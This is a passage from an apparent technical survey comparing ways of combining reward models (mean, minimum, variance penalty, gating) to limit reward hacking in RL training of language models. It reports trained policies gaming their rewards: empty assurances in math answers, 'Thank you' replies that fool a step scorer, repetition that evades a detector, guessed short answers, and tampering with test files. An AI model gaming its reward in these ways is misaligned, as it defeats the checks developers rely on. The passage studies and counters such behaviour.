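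This theorem is about the mean, but as the number of models grows, their minimum approaches the lowest score that any such model could give. If that score is equally far below the average for every response, the policy follows the same shared bias as with the mean. Otherwise, taking the minimum lowers the scores of the responses with the largest gap most, even when the models are right on average. The mean is therefore the better choice when there are many unbiased models.

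Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an inequality for any two bounded rewards, including the minimum and the true reward. The closer these two are on the starting policy's responses, the less true reward the policy can lose. But a constant in the inequality can be as large as $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ for rewards between −1 and 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 5 billion, so the guarantee has little practical value under a weak KL penalty.

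### Compare runs at equal KL divergence

Suppose a policy trained on the minimum shows less reward hacking than one trained on the mean after the same number of steps. There are three possible explanations:

- **Prevention:** the policy avoids the hacking however long training continues.
- **Delay:** the policy is heading for the same failures but has not reached them yet.
- **Relocation:** the policy has replaced one kind of failure with another.

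There is a serious possibility that training on the minimum only delays the decline in held-out score, because tied groups and noisier scores can slow learning. A comparison at equal steps may then compare a policy that has changed a lot with one that has changed little. A developer can check for this by plotting the held-out score against KL divergence from the starting policy as well as against steps. If both runs follow the same curve against KL, but the run trained on the minimum moves along it more slowly, the minimum has only delayed the decline.

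In the first example, the policy trained on the mean has a KL divergence of 1.55 from the starting policy, and the one trained on the minimum has 1.02. If a weaker penalty lets the policy trained on the minimum also reach 1.55, its average quality drops from 0.64 to 0.52. That is still better than the 0.37 under the mean, but the benefit is about half as large. In 48% of cases, this policy also gives the response that all five scorers overrate, compared with 21% under the mean.

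Equal KL divergence is an imperfect standard for comparing runs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence. Suppose one response in a million scores 1,000 because of an error. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. Taking the minimum makes such extremes much rarer if the rewards' errors are independent, but it does nothing about errors they share. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, but it is still sensible to compare runs at several KL values and inspect the highest-scoring responses individually.

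Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give a good example of how to check whether a method only delays reward hacking, although their method is not a minimum. They trained language models to answer medical and science questions, using a judge model to score each answer against a list of criteria. Their dropout method leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family graded the policy on separate benchmarks. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

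Dropping about half the criteria made the decline smaller, and Yang and colleagues made three checks on whether this was only a delay:

1. They compared the reward on the full list of criteria. Late in the medical run, it was 97.6% with dropout and 98.0% without, so dropout had not simply slowed learning.
2. They extended training to two full passes through the data, and the difference persisted.
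3. They compared the extended runs at points where the training judge had wrongly credited the same share of criteria. In the medical run, the stronger judge still scored the dropout policy 0.2 to 2.5 points higher.

The third check is based on one run per condition, and dropout reduced the decline without preventing it. With dropout, the stronger judge's score on science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

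### Use a held-out scorer of a different kind

A larger held-out scorer of the same type may miss the same errors as the scorers used in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on medical questions with an accurate judge and a list of criteria for each question. Three leading models from different developers then compared the trained policy with the original one. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise, and a better judge using the same criteria would have missed these losses.

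*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in clinical consultation. Training raised the coverage score by 5 points, but appropriateness, which the training reward did not include, fell by 28. Two judges who were given no criteria both preferred the untrained model. But in dialogue and writing both preferred the trained policy, so using a different kind of scorer doesn't always change which model is preferred.

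The held-out scorer makes errors too. When it underrates a response, all the training scorers seem to overrate that response together, which looks exactly like a shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, but it appeared to be 1.63 when measured against a held-out scorer whose noise had a variance of 1.

The correction uses two held-out scorers, each giving a separate estimate of the error. The covariance of the two estimates recovers the true variance if the held-out scorers' mistakes are independent of each other and of the training scorers' mistakes. In the simulation, the corrected figure was 0.62. Real scorers may not meet this condition. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of held-out scorer can change the conclusion. Where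 a task allows an exact check, such as comparison with a known answer, pairing that check with a held-out judge is better than using two judges.

### Sort the failures by type

Correcting one scoring error can shift the problem to behavior that a single held-out score doesn't measure. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward of a small language model. As they strengthened the penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

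Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that relocates it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. The test has to use responses from the trained policies and measure features that the fix did not target. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published papers they surveyed on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out relocation.

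For a minimum, it also helps to sort failures by how many training scorers overrated the response. This requires scoring samples from both the policy trained on the minimum and the policy trained on the mean with every training scorer. If the minimum works as intended, failures that only one or two scorers overrate should become rare. If failures that all the scorers overrate become more common at the same time, the policy has shifted to exploiting the error they share.

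Developers should compare the number of failures of each type per 1,000 responses, not each type's share of the total. If the minimum cuts individual failures from 80 to 10 and leaves shared failures at 20, the shared type goes from 20% to 67% of all failures without becoming more common. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found that combining a policy against hacking with a channel for escalating problems lowered the hacking rate across eight models from 23.6% to 5.3%. The reduction was uneven, with hard-coded answers falling more than tampering with test files.

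The categories also have to cover more than mistakes in applying the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge had wrongly credited a criterion. In about a third, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another third, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, and in the rest it accepted a loose match. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, in nearly the same proportions. All three categories describe mistakes in applying the criteria, so they could not show the loss of accuracy and conciseness that the judges without criteria noticed.

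The held-out score and the failure counts together suggest the following readings.

| Minimum compared with mean, at equal KL divergence | Failures per 1,000 responses | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score is higher and stays higher | Fewer, and no type is more common | Prevention of the types counted |
| Held-out score is the same | Same types, about equally common | Delay, if the minimum looked better at equal steps |
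| Held-out score is no higher | One type is rarer, another more common | Relocation |
| Held-out score is higher | One type is rarer, another more common | A real gain with some relocation |

Interpreting the results requires several training runs per method, because differences between random seeds can be as large as the effect. The runs should also continue well past the point where the held-out score of the policy trained on the mean starts to decline. If training ends before the held-out score of the policy trained on the minimum has peaked, the developer can't yet tell whether the minimum prevents reward hacking or only delays it.

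## Experiments with several reward models of one quality

The most direct tests of the minimum use ensembles of reward models that all estimate the same quality, usually how much people would prefer a response. In these experiments, an ensemble generally beats a single reward model, but results differ on whether the minimum beats the mean and whether any ensemble can stop reward hacking.

### Five reward models and a larger judge

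Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test, using a setup from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large held-out scorer stands in for human judgment. The scorer labels pairs of responses to train the smaller reward models. It can then score the policy throughout training, which would be far too expensive with people. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models in most experiments had 44 million.

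The first test used best-of-$n$ selection, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and involved no policy training. Selecting the best of $n$ responses moves the output away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 8.4 for 12,500 responses. With clean labels, neither the minimum nor the mean showed any overoptimization. With noisy labels, the mean's held-out score eventually declined and the minimum's did not.

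How much this matters is harder to judge. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles improved the final held-out score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages have no fixed meaning, because the zero point of a preference-trained scorer is arbitrary. Win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, responses selected using the minimum beat those selected using a single reward model 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the mean. That difference is smaller than the variation between the single models.

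The second test trained the policy with PPO for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, using the minimum reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 removed it without a noticeable loss in performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, removing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which also lowered the final score considerably. In the main comparison with noisy labels, each method used the penalty that gave it the best final score, which was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the minimum. Part of the minimum's advantage is therefore that it works with a weaker penalty.

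Longer runs of 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a penalty of 0.01, also stayed close to their best held-out score. This makes it less likely that the ensembles had only delayed the decline. However, the ensemble and the penalty together produced this stability.

Accuracy on held-out preference data would not have identified a safe reward model in advance, which is a practical reason to use several. Of the five models, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did.

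A stable held-out score doesn't guarantee good answers, though, because a scorer trained on general preferences doesn't reliably catch factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on the minimum named the right one but placed it about 43 miles away, roughly three times the real distance.

### Penalizing disagreement instead

Coste and colleagues also tested a variance penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's variance from its mean:

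$$R(x,y) = \bar R - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - \bar R\right)^2.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean of the $k$ scores. The table compares the three aggregates for $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The variance penalty is more forgiving than the minimum when one model gives a slightly low score, and much harsher when one model gives an extremely high one. It can even fall when a score rises. Its slope with respect to score $i$ is

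$$\frac{1}{k}\left[1 - 2\lambda\,(R_i - \bar R)\right],$$

which is negative once that score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean, or 1 point in this example. The minimum never falls when a score rises, and it has no coefficient to tune. Neither aggregate does anything about the last row if all five models are wrong.

The variance penalty and the minimum performed about equally well. Under noise, the variance penalty's best-of-$n$ win rate was 58.2%, almost the same as the minimum's. With reward models of 7 million parameters, PPO policies trained on the variance penalty beat those trained on a single model 59.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 50.8% for the mean. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked, so the need to tune it is not a serious objection to the variance penalty.

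With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models' scores grew during PPO to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on their mean, but to only about 1.2 times under the variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean moves the policy towards responses that some of the models overrate.

### Human labels and different pretraining

*Helping or Herding?* used preferences from people instead of a larger model, and varied how much the reward models had in common. The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They built two types of ensemble, each with five models. In one type, the models had different pretraining seeds. In the other, they shared their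 pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, like those of Coste and colleagues.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but differed in which responses they scored highest. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they didn't. A model tends to overrate the response it selects, and models with the same pretraining repeat much of this error. On average, the largest models gave their own selections a score of 2.88, while other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35.

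The paper compares the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation and the minimum of the rewards. The table shows how often a T5 scorer larger than any of the reward models rated the selected response above one from the starting policy.

| Largest reward models | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
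| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The minimum was generally better than a single model but worse than the mean. For summaries, however, with the smallest reward models and different pretraining, the minimum won 72.7% of comparisons and the mean 72.1%. Diversity of pretraining mattered more for summaries than the choice between minimum and mean, since at all three sizes the minimum over models with different pretraining beat the mean over models with the same pretraining. In dialogue, these two tied at the smaller sizes, and the mean over models with the same pretraining won at the largest.

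The paper calls the minimum "inferior to the alternatives", but its full numerical results for reinforcement learning omit it. Those results show clear reward hacking with the mean. The next table gives the held-out score in dialogue as the KL penalty weakens, for policies trained with the smallest reward models.

| Reward | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
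| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The held-out score falls in every row, but much less with different pretraining. With the largest reward models, the same change in the penalty improves the held-out score in all three cases.

The T5 scorer was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a larger general-purpose language model, to compare responses. Its comparisons revealed more reward hacking than the T5 scores did, but still favored policies trained with ensembles over those trained with a single model.

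### Hacks that all the reward models favored

*Helping or Herding?* then examined what the trained policies wrote, and found five hacks that survived the ensemble:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length.
- These summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
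- The news summaries also left out numbers, which removed one way of being wrong.

The ensembles in this analysis averaged the rewards of models with different pretraining. Taking the minimum instead would not have blocked a hack that all the models rewarded. For the news summaries, policies trained separately on each of the five models developed the same habits, so all five models probably rewarded them. The evidence on lists is less clear, since only three of the five separately trained policies used them about as often as the ensemble's policy did. The other two reward models may have rewarded lists less, in which case the minimum could have reduced this hack, but the paper did not test this.

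Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute these results to the bias that, according to their theorem, remains in a large ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* also suggests why the models agree when they are wrong. Ensembles tend to reflect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but they underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy into such regions, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

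### How far the two papers disagree

| | Coste and colleagues | *Helping or Herding?* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Larger reward model, with or without random flips | People |
| Differences between reward models | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning or pretraining seed |
| Most responses per prompt in best-of-$n$ | 12,500 | 64 |
| KL divergence at that number | 8.4 | At most 3.2 |
| Numerical results for the minimum | Best-of-$n$ and PPO | Best-of-$n$ |

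Both papers find that ensembles beat single reward models, and that a policy trained with PPO can still overoptimize an ensemble when the KL penalty is absent or too weak. They tested the minimum under different conditions, which may explain why their results on it seem to conflict. *Helping or Herding?* selects from at most 64 responses, which exploits the reward models' errors only slightly, so the minimum has less overoptimization to prevent. Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail only under much stronger selection and with noisy labels.

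The labels may matter even more. Random flips are unlikely to make the reward models favor the same feature, such as length. They make the models disagree more, as Coste and colleagues observed from the start of training, and taking the minimum can help only when the models disagree. Human annotators can consistently prefer superficial features, and every reward model trained on their labels can learn that preference. In the simulated setup, a bias of the large model would count as part of the true reward, so the experiment could not detect its exploitation as reward hacking.

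The two papers also measure KL divergence differently. For PPO, Coste and colleagues average half the squared logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained and starting policies. This approximates KL divergence well only when the ratio is close to 1. Their PPO curves can be compared with each other, but not with their best-of-$n$ curves or with the other paper's results.

The remaining disagreement is about how general the success is. Coste and colleagues showed that optimizing the minimum with a small KL penalty can prevent overoptimization of small reward models, as measured by the model that supplied the labels. *Helping or Herding?* showed that ensembles trained on human labels can share errors that a policy learns to exploit. The second result makes it unsafe to generalize from the first, but it isn't a failed replication, because the paper reports no PPO run on the minimum.

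### Later comparisons that include the minimum

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared their method with several baselines, including the minimum over four reward models. A reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels. The smaller reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy had 7 billion. The paper reports that most of the baselines still overoptimized, and that the ensembles in particular could not handle responses unlike the reward models' training data.

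Their method predicts which tokens could follow at each point in responses from that data, and gives any other token the lowest possible value. To justify this, they checked how often a single reward model agreed with the larger one when comparing new responses with the starting policy's. It agreed 75.9% of the time when the new responses contained only tokens the method predicted could follow, but 58.1% of the time otherwise, not far above chance. This shows that the reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar responses, but not that four reward models make the same mistakes there, which is the explanation Dai and colleagues take from *Helping or Herding?*.

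A more recent comparison is less favorable to the minimum. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained a reward model with several interchangeable parts, then averaged them into a single network. It compared this network with four-model ensembles trained on human preferences, using PPO with the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues had recommended. GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, then compared the policies' answers.

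| Ensemble reward | Fu and Xue's policy won | Tied | Fu and Xue's policy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The minimum did worst of the three. A second version of the new reward model gave the same order, and the policy trained on it lost slightly to the policy trained on the mean. This evidence is indirect, because the ensemble policies were not compared with each other directly, but it matches the larger-model results in *Helping or Herding?*, which also used human labels and found the minimum behind the mean. In a separate test of accuracy on preferences for helpful answers, the three aggregates scored between 54.6% and 55.0%, so a developer could not have predicted their order from accuracy.

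The reward models in all these ensembles had at most 3 billion parameters. The results may not hold for much larger reward models, which could make fewer errors but share more of them.

### Sharing one network

An ensemble is expensive because every reward model has to score every response. In Fu and Xue's measurements, four models took 4.04 times as long as one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, reduced the cost by using one language model with three output layers, or heads. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of features $f(x,y)$, each head computes a weighted sum of them, and the reward is the lowest of the three:

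$$R(x,y) = \min_i\; w_i \cdot f(x,y).$$

The policy had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained for 15 passes through the data, with a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the held-out scorer. With a single reward model, the held-out score rose and then fell. The three-headed model avoided much of this decline and reached a score similar to that of three separate models. It also needed only one pass through the preference data, compared with three for each separate model.

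The heads share features, so if a bad response has the same features as a good one, every head scores the two equally and no aggregate can separate them. The separate models also started from the same pretrained network, which makes the similar results less surprising. Ahmed and colleagues did not test models with different pretraining, which had worked better in *Helping or Herding?*. They chose three heads, saying that earlier work had found no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gap between three and four reward models, and little gain from a fifth.

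Ahmed and colleagues borrowed the minimum partly from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. An algorithm may overestimate the value of an action missing from the record, so a common safeguard is to take a pessimistic value from several estimates. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) diversifies the estimates, and *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) argues that their independence matters. The comparison with reward models is loose because a reward model's scores don't feed back into its own training. Value estimates usually train on other value estimates, so an error can spread from one step to earlier ones.

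### Taking the minimum over policies

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x).$$

A DPO policy can therefore also serve as a reward model, and it can overoptimize in the same way. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduces PEPO, which splits the preference data into separate parts, trains one policy on each and takes the lowest of their implied rewards. Substituting that minimum into the formula for the best policy gives

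$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \min_i\; c_i(x)\,\pi_i(y \mid x),$$

where the factors $c_i(x)$ align the arbitrary zeros of the implied rewards.

Suppose one policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, another gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and both factors are 1. The lowest probabilities for the three responses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so PEPO gives them 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. Averaging the two policies would give 40%, 20% and 40%. The minimum favors the response on which the policies agree. To sample a response, PEPO draws one from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to its lowest probability divided by its probability under that policy. In this example, PEPO accepts 40% of draws, so it needs 2.5 draws per response on average. Sampling takes longer the more the policies disagree, so the larger experiments use a faster approximation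 that works token by token.

The paper proves that the amount of data PEPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. If PEPO is compared with a good policy that always gives a response making up 10% of the data, the coverage factor is 10. For a policy that always gives a response making up 0.1% of the data, the factor would be 1,000. The standard guarantee for DPO depends on whichever possible policy the data cover worst.

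The proof applies when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite, and its bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a language model. The proof also requires 43 policies for 100 prompts, 10 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three.

In those experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and stabilized. PEPO's best win rate was 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. The main comparisons don't include an average of the same policies, so they can't show how much of the gain came from taking the minimum.

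PEPO also shows a drawback of making ensemble members more independent. It splits the data so that no two policies learn from the same labels, which leaves each policy with fewer labels. With two of the models, adding more policies made the results worse. Coste and colleagues had trained every reward model on all the data because splitting it would have left each model with less.

### Four evaluators that approved wrong answers

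Developers can also use a language model to judge responses without training it on preferences. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "yes". In the first experiment, the model judged its own answers, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

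Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the current version of the model being trained and fixed copies of three models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the answer was wrong.

This result is for a mean of logarithms, which is already fairly strict. If three evaluators give a yes a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, while averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29. One firm objection therefore lowered the reward considerably, and the policy still found answers that scored well. The minimum, 0.01 in this example, would be stricter still and could have helped if one evaluator consistently rejected the bad solutions. No published runs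 from 2026 appear to train a policy on the lowest of several language-model judges, so this remains untested.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding more evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts again used the model that judged itself, but included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined slightly when they did it for only 1%.

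## Experiments with rewards for different requirements

When rewards measure different requirements rather than the same quality, training can fail even if every scorer is accurate, because one requirement is often much easier to meet than the others.

### The worst step of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers often rank solutions by their lowest step score, since a single wrong step can make the answer wrong. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, a method that applies the same rule during training.

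Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. PURE first transforms the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the $n$ steps into

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

with a temperature $T$ of 0.1, and then adds them up as usual. The fraction is the softmin weight. If one step is clearly the worst, it keeps almost its full score and the others drop to about zero. The table shows the credit for a solution whose third step is wrong, before subtracting a baseline.

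| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Under the sum, even the wrong step gets positive credit, and adding steps that score well can raise a solution's reward. Cheng and colleagues' process reward model gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem. A policy trained on the sum learned to write such remarks without solving anything.

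The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models, trained on about 8,000 math problems with a small KL penalty. With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from the 39.5% that the 7-billion-parameter math model scored before this training. With PURE, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a policy trained only on checked final answers.

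Around step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether more steps follow, and these replies scored highly. Taking the minimum may even encourage this hack, since adding a step can lower the lowest score but never raise it. Every run that relied on process rewards alone ended this way. PURE therefore delayed reward hacking by about 245 steps compared with the sum, and the policy hacked the reward with empty answers instead of endless preparation.

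Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, but not in the runs that summed the scores. The best average accuracy rose to 53.3%, but nearly all of that gain came from the AMC23 benchmark, where accuracy went from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average was 46.0% with this reward and 45.4% without it, so its main benefit was stability.

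When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, however, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. Using a detector to give these solutions no reward helped little, because the policy found kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

PURE takes the minimum over steps scored by one model, not over different rewards. If that model overrates a type of reply, no other scorer can lower the reward. The comparison with a sum also doesn't show that a minimum is necessary. Training on the mean step score might have been more stable too, because a mean, unlike a sum, doesn't grow with the number of steps.

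### Correctness and brevity

*Multi-Reward Hacking*, by Li and colleagues, reports the most direct test of training on the minimum of rewards for different requirements. It first explains why adding the rewards fails, using a policy with three options. The policy can do nothing useful and receive no reward. It can take an easy route, which always meets the second requirement and is correct with probability $\eta$. Or it can take a hard route, which is correct with probability $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$ and meets the second requirement with probability $\eta$.

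Let $f(a,b)$ be the aggregate reward, where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $b$ is 1 if the answer meets the second requirement. If $f$ treats the two requirements alike, the easy route's expected reward exceeds the hard route's by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\left[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\right].$$

Li and colleagues prove that if $f$ also gives some reward for meeting only one requirement, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, the average GRPO update leads to the easy route from any starting point. The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, because $\min(1,0)$ and $\min(0,0)$ are both 0. The difference between the routes is then zero, so the minimum doesn't favor the hard route either.

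The table shows this for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The last column shows trust-anchored gating, the alternative Li and colleagues propose. It gives no points for a wrong answer, half a point for a correct answer that misses the second requirement, and a full point for meeting both.

| Route | Correct | Brief | Sum | Minimum | Trust-anchored gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 100% | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
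| Hard | 91% | 10% | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

When two routes earn the same reward, the average GRPO update favors the one that was more likely at the start. The outcome of training on the minimum of the rewards therefore depends on the starting policy.

In the experiments, an answer to a math problem received one reward for being correct and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Training lasted 500 steps without a KL penalty. The main measure was pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

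| Model | Training reward | Pass@4 | Short and correct | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.006 | 479 |
| | Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.043 | 328 |
| | Sum | 0.138 | 0.119 | 9 |
| | Minimum | 0.142 | 0.125 | 9 |
| | Trust-anchored gating | 0.453 | 0.164 | 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | None (untrained) | 0.076 | 0.003 | 497 |
| | Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.118 | 310 |
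| | Sum | 0.220 | 0.207 | 9 |
| | Minimum | 0.219 | 0.205 | 9 |
| | Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 0.332 | 175 |

The minimum did no better than the sum. Under both, the policies ended up writing only a guessed answer.

The fourth column gives each policy's average score on the minimum, which is 1 exactly when an answer is both short and correct. The policies trained on the minimum scored 0.125 and 0.205, while those trained with gating scored 0.164 and 0.332. Better policies for the minimum therefore existed, but training on the minimum didn't produce them, so at least part of the failure was due to optimization.

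The other rows suggest how this happened. At the start, the models gave a short, correct answer only 0.6% and 0.3% of the time, so at most about 5% and 2% of groups of eight would have contained one. Guessing was also an easy way to improve. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on correctness alone solved many problems, but only 4.3% of its answers were both short and correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. To do better than guessing, the policy had to solve problems first and then shorten its solutions. Gating gives half a point for a correct answer that is too long, while the minimum gives nothing.

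The minimum gave points only to answers that met both requirements, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. The accuracy of single answers rose from 0.068 to 0.125 for the smaller model and from 0.049 to 0.205 for the larger one. Some of that increase may come from avoiding the 512-token limit, which probably cut off many of the untrained models' answers. But policies trained on correctness alone reached 0.310 and 0.503.

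The starting policy mattered, as the three-option model predicts. Li and colleagues also trained two Llama models on problems they could already solve about half the time, with a limit of 128 tokens. The policies trained on the minimum kept reasoning within the limit and reached accuracies between 0.55 and 0.62, close to the 0.657 and 0.627 reached with gating. Both models reached 0.766 when trained on correctness alone.

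### When the requirements conflict

In a second experiment, any negative answer earned the extra reward, to imitate a faulty grader. The correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems given to the Qwen models. The table shows pass@4, with the share of negative answers in brackets.

| Model | Correctness alone | Sum | Minimum | Trust-anchored gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 (4%) | 0.026 (100%) | 0.387 (4%) | 0.494 (3%) |
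| Qwen3-4B | 0.634 (4%) | 0.041 (100%) | 0.051 (76%) | 0.632 (4%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.939 (7%) | 0.081 (99%) | 0.083 (95%) | 0.935 (7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.926 (8%) | 0.075 (100%) | 0.235 (82%) | 0.936 (7%) |

Training on the minimum of the rewards kept the smallest model from giving negative answers, but that model also learned less. The other three models gave mostly negative answers, even though a wrong negative answer earned no reward.

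Tied groups probably explain this. If the correct answer to a problem is positive, no response can earn both rewards, so all the responses in a group tie at zero and the group has no effect on the policy. On the few problems with a negative solution, training pushes the policy towards negative answers. If the policy then gives negative answers to the other problems too, training doesn't correct it, and these runs had no KL penalty to limit the change. Before using a minimum, a developer should check that the policy can meet all the requirements together on most prompts.

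### Rewarding the second requirement only after the first

For any number of rewards, trust-anchored gating uses

$$R = R_1\,\frac{1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_{k \ge 2} \lambda_k},$$

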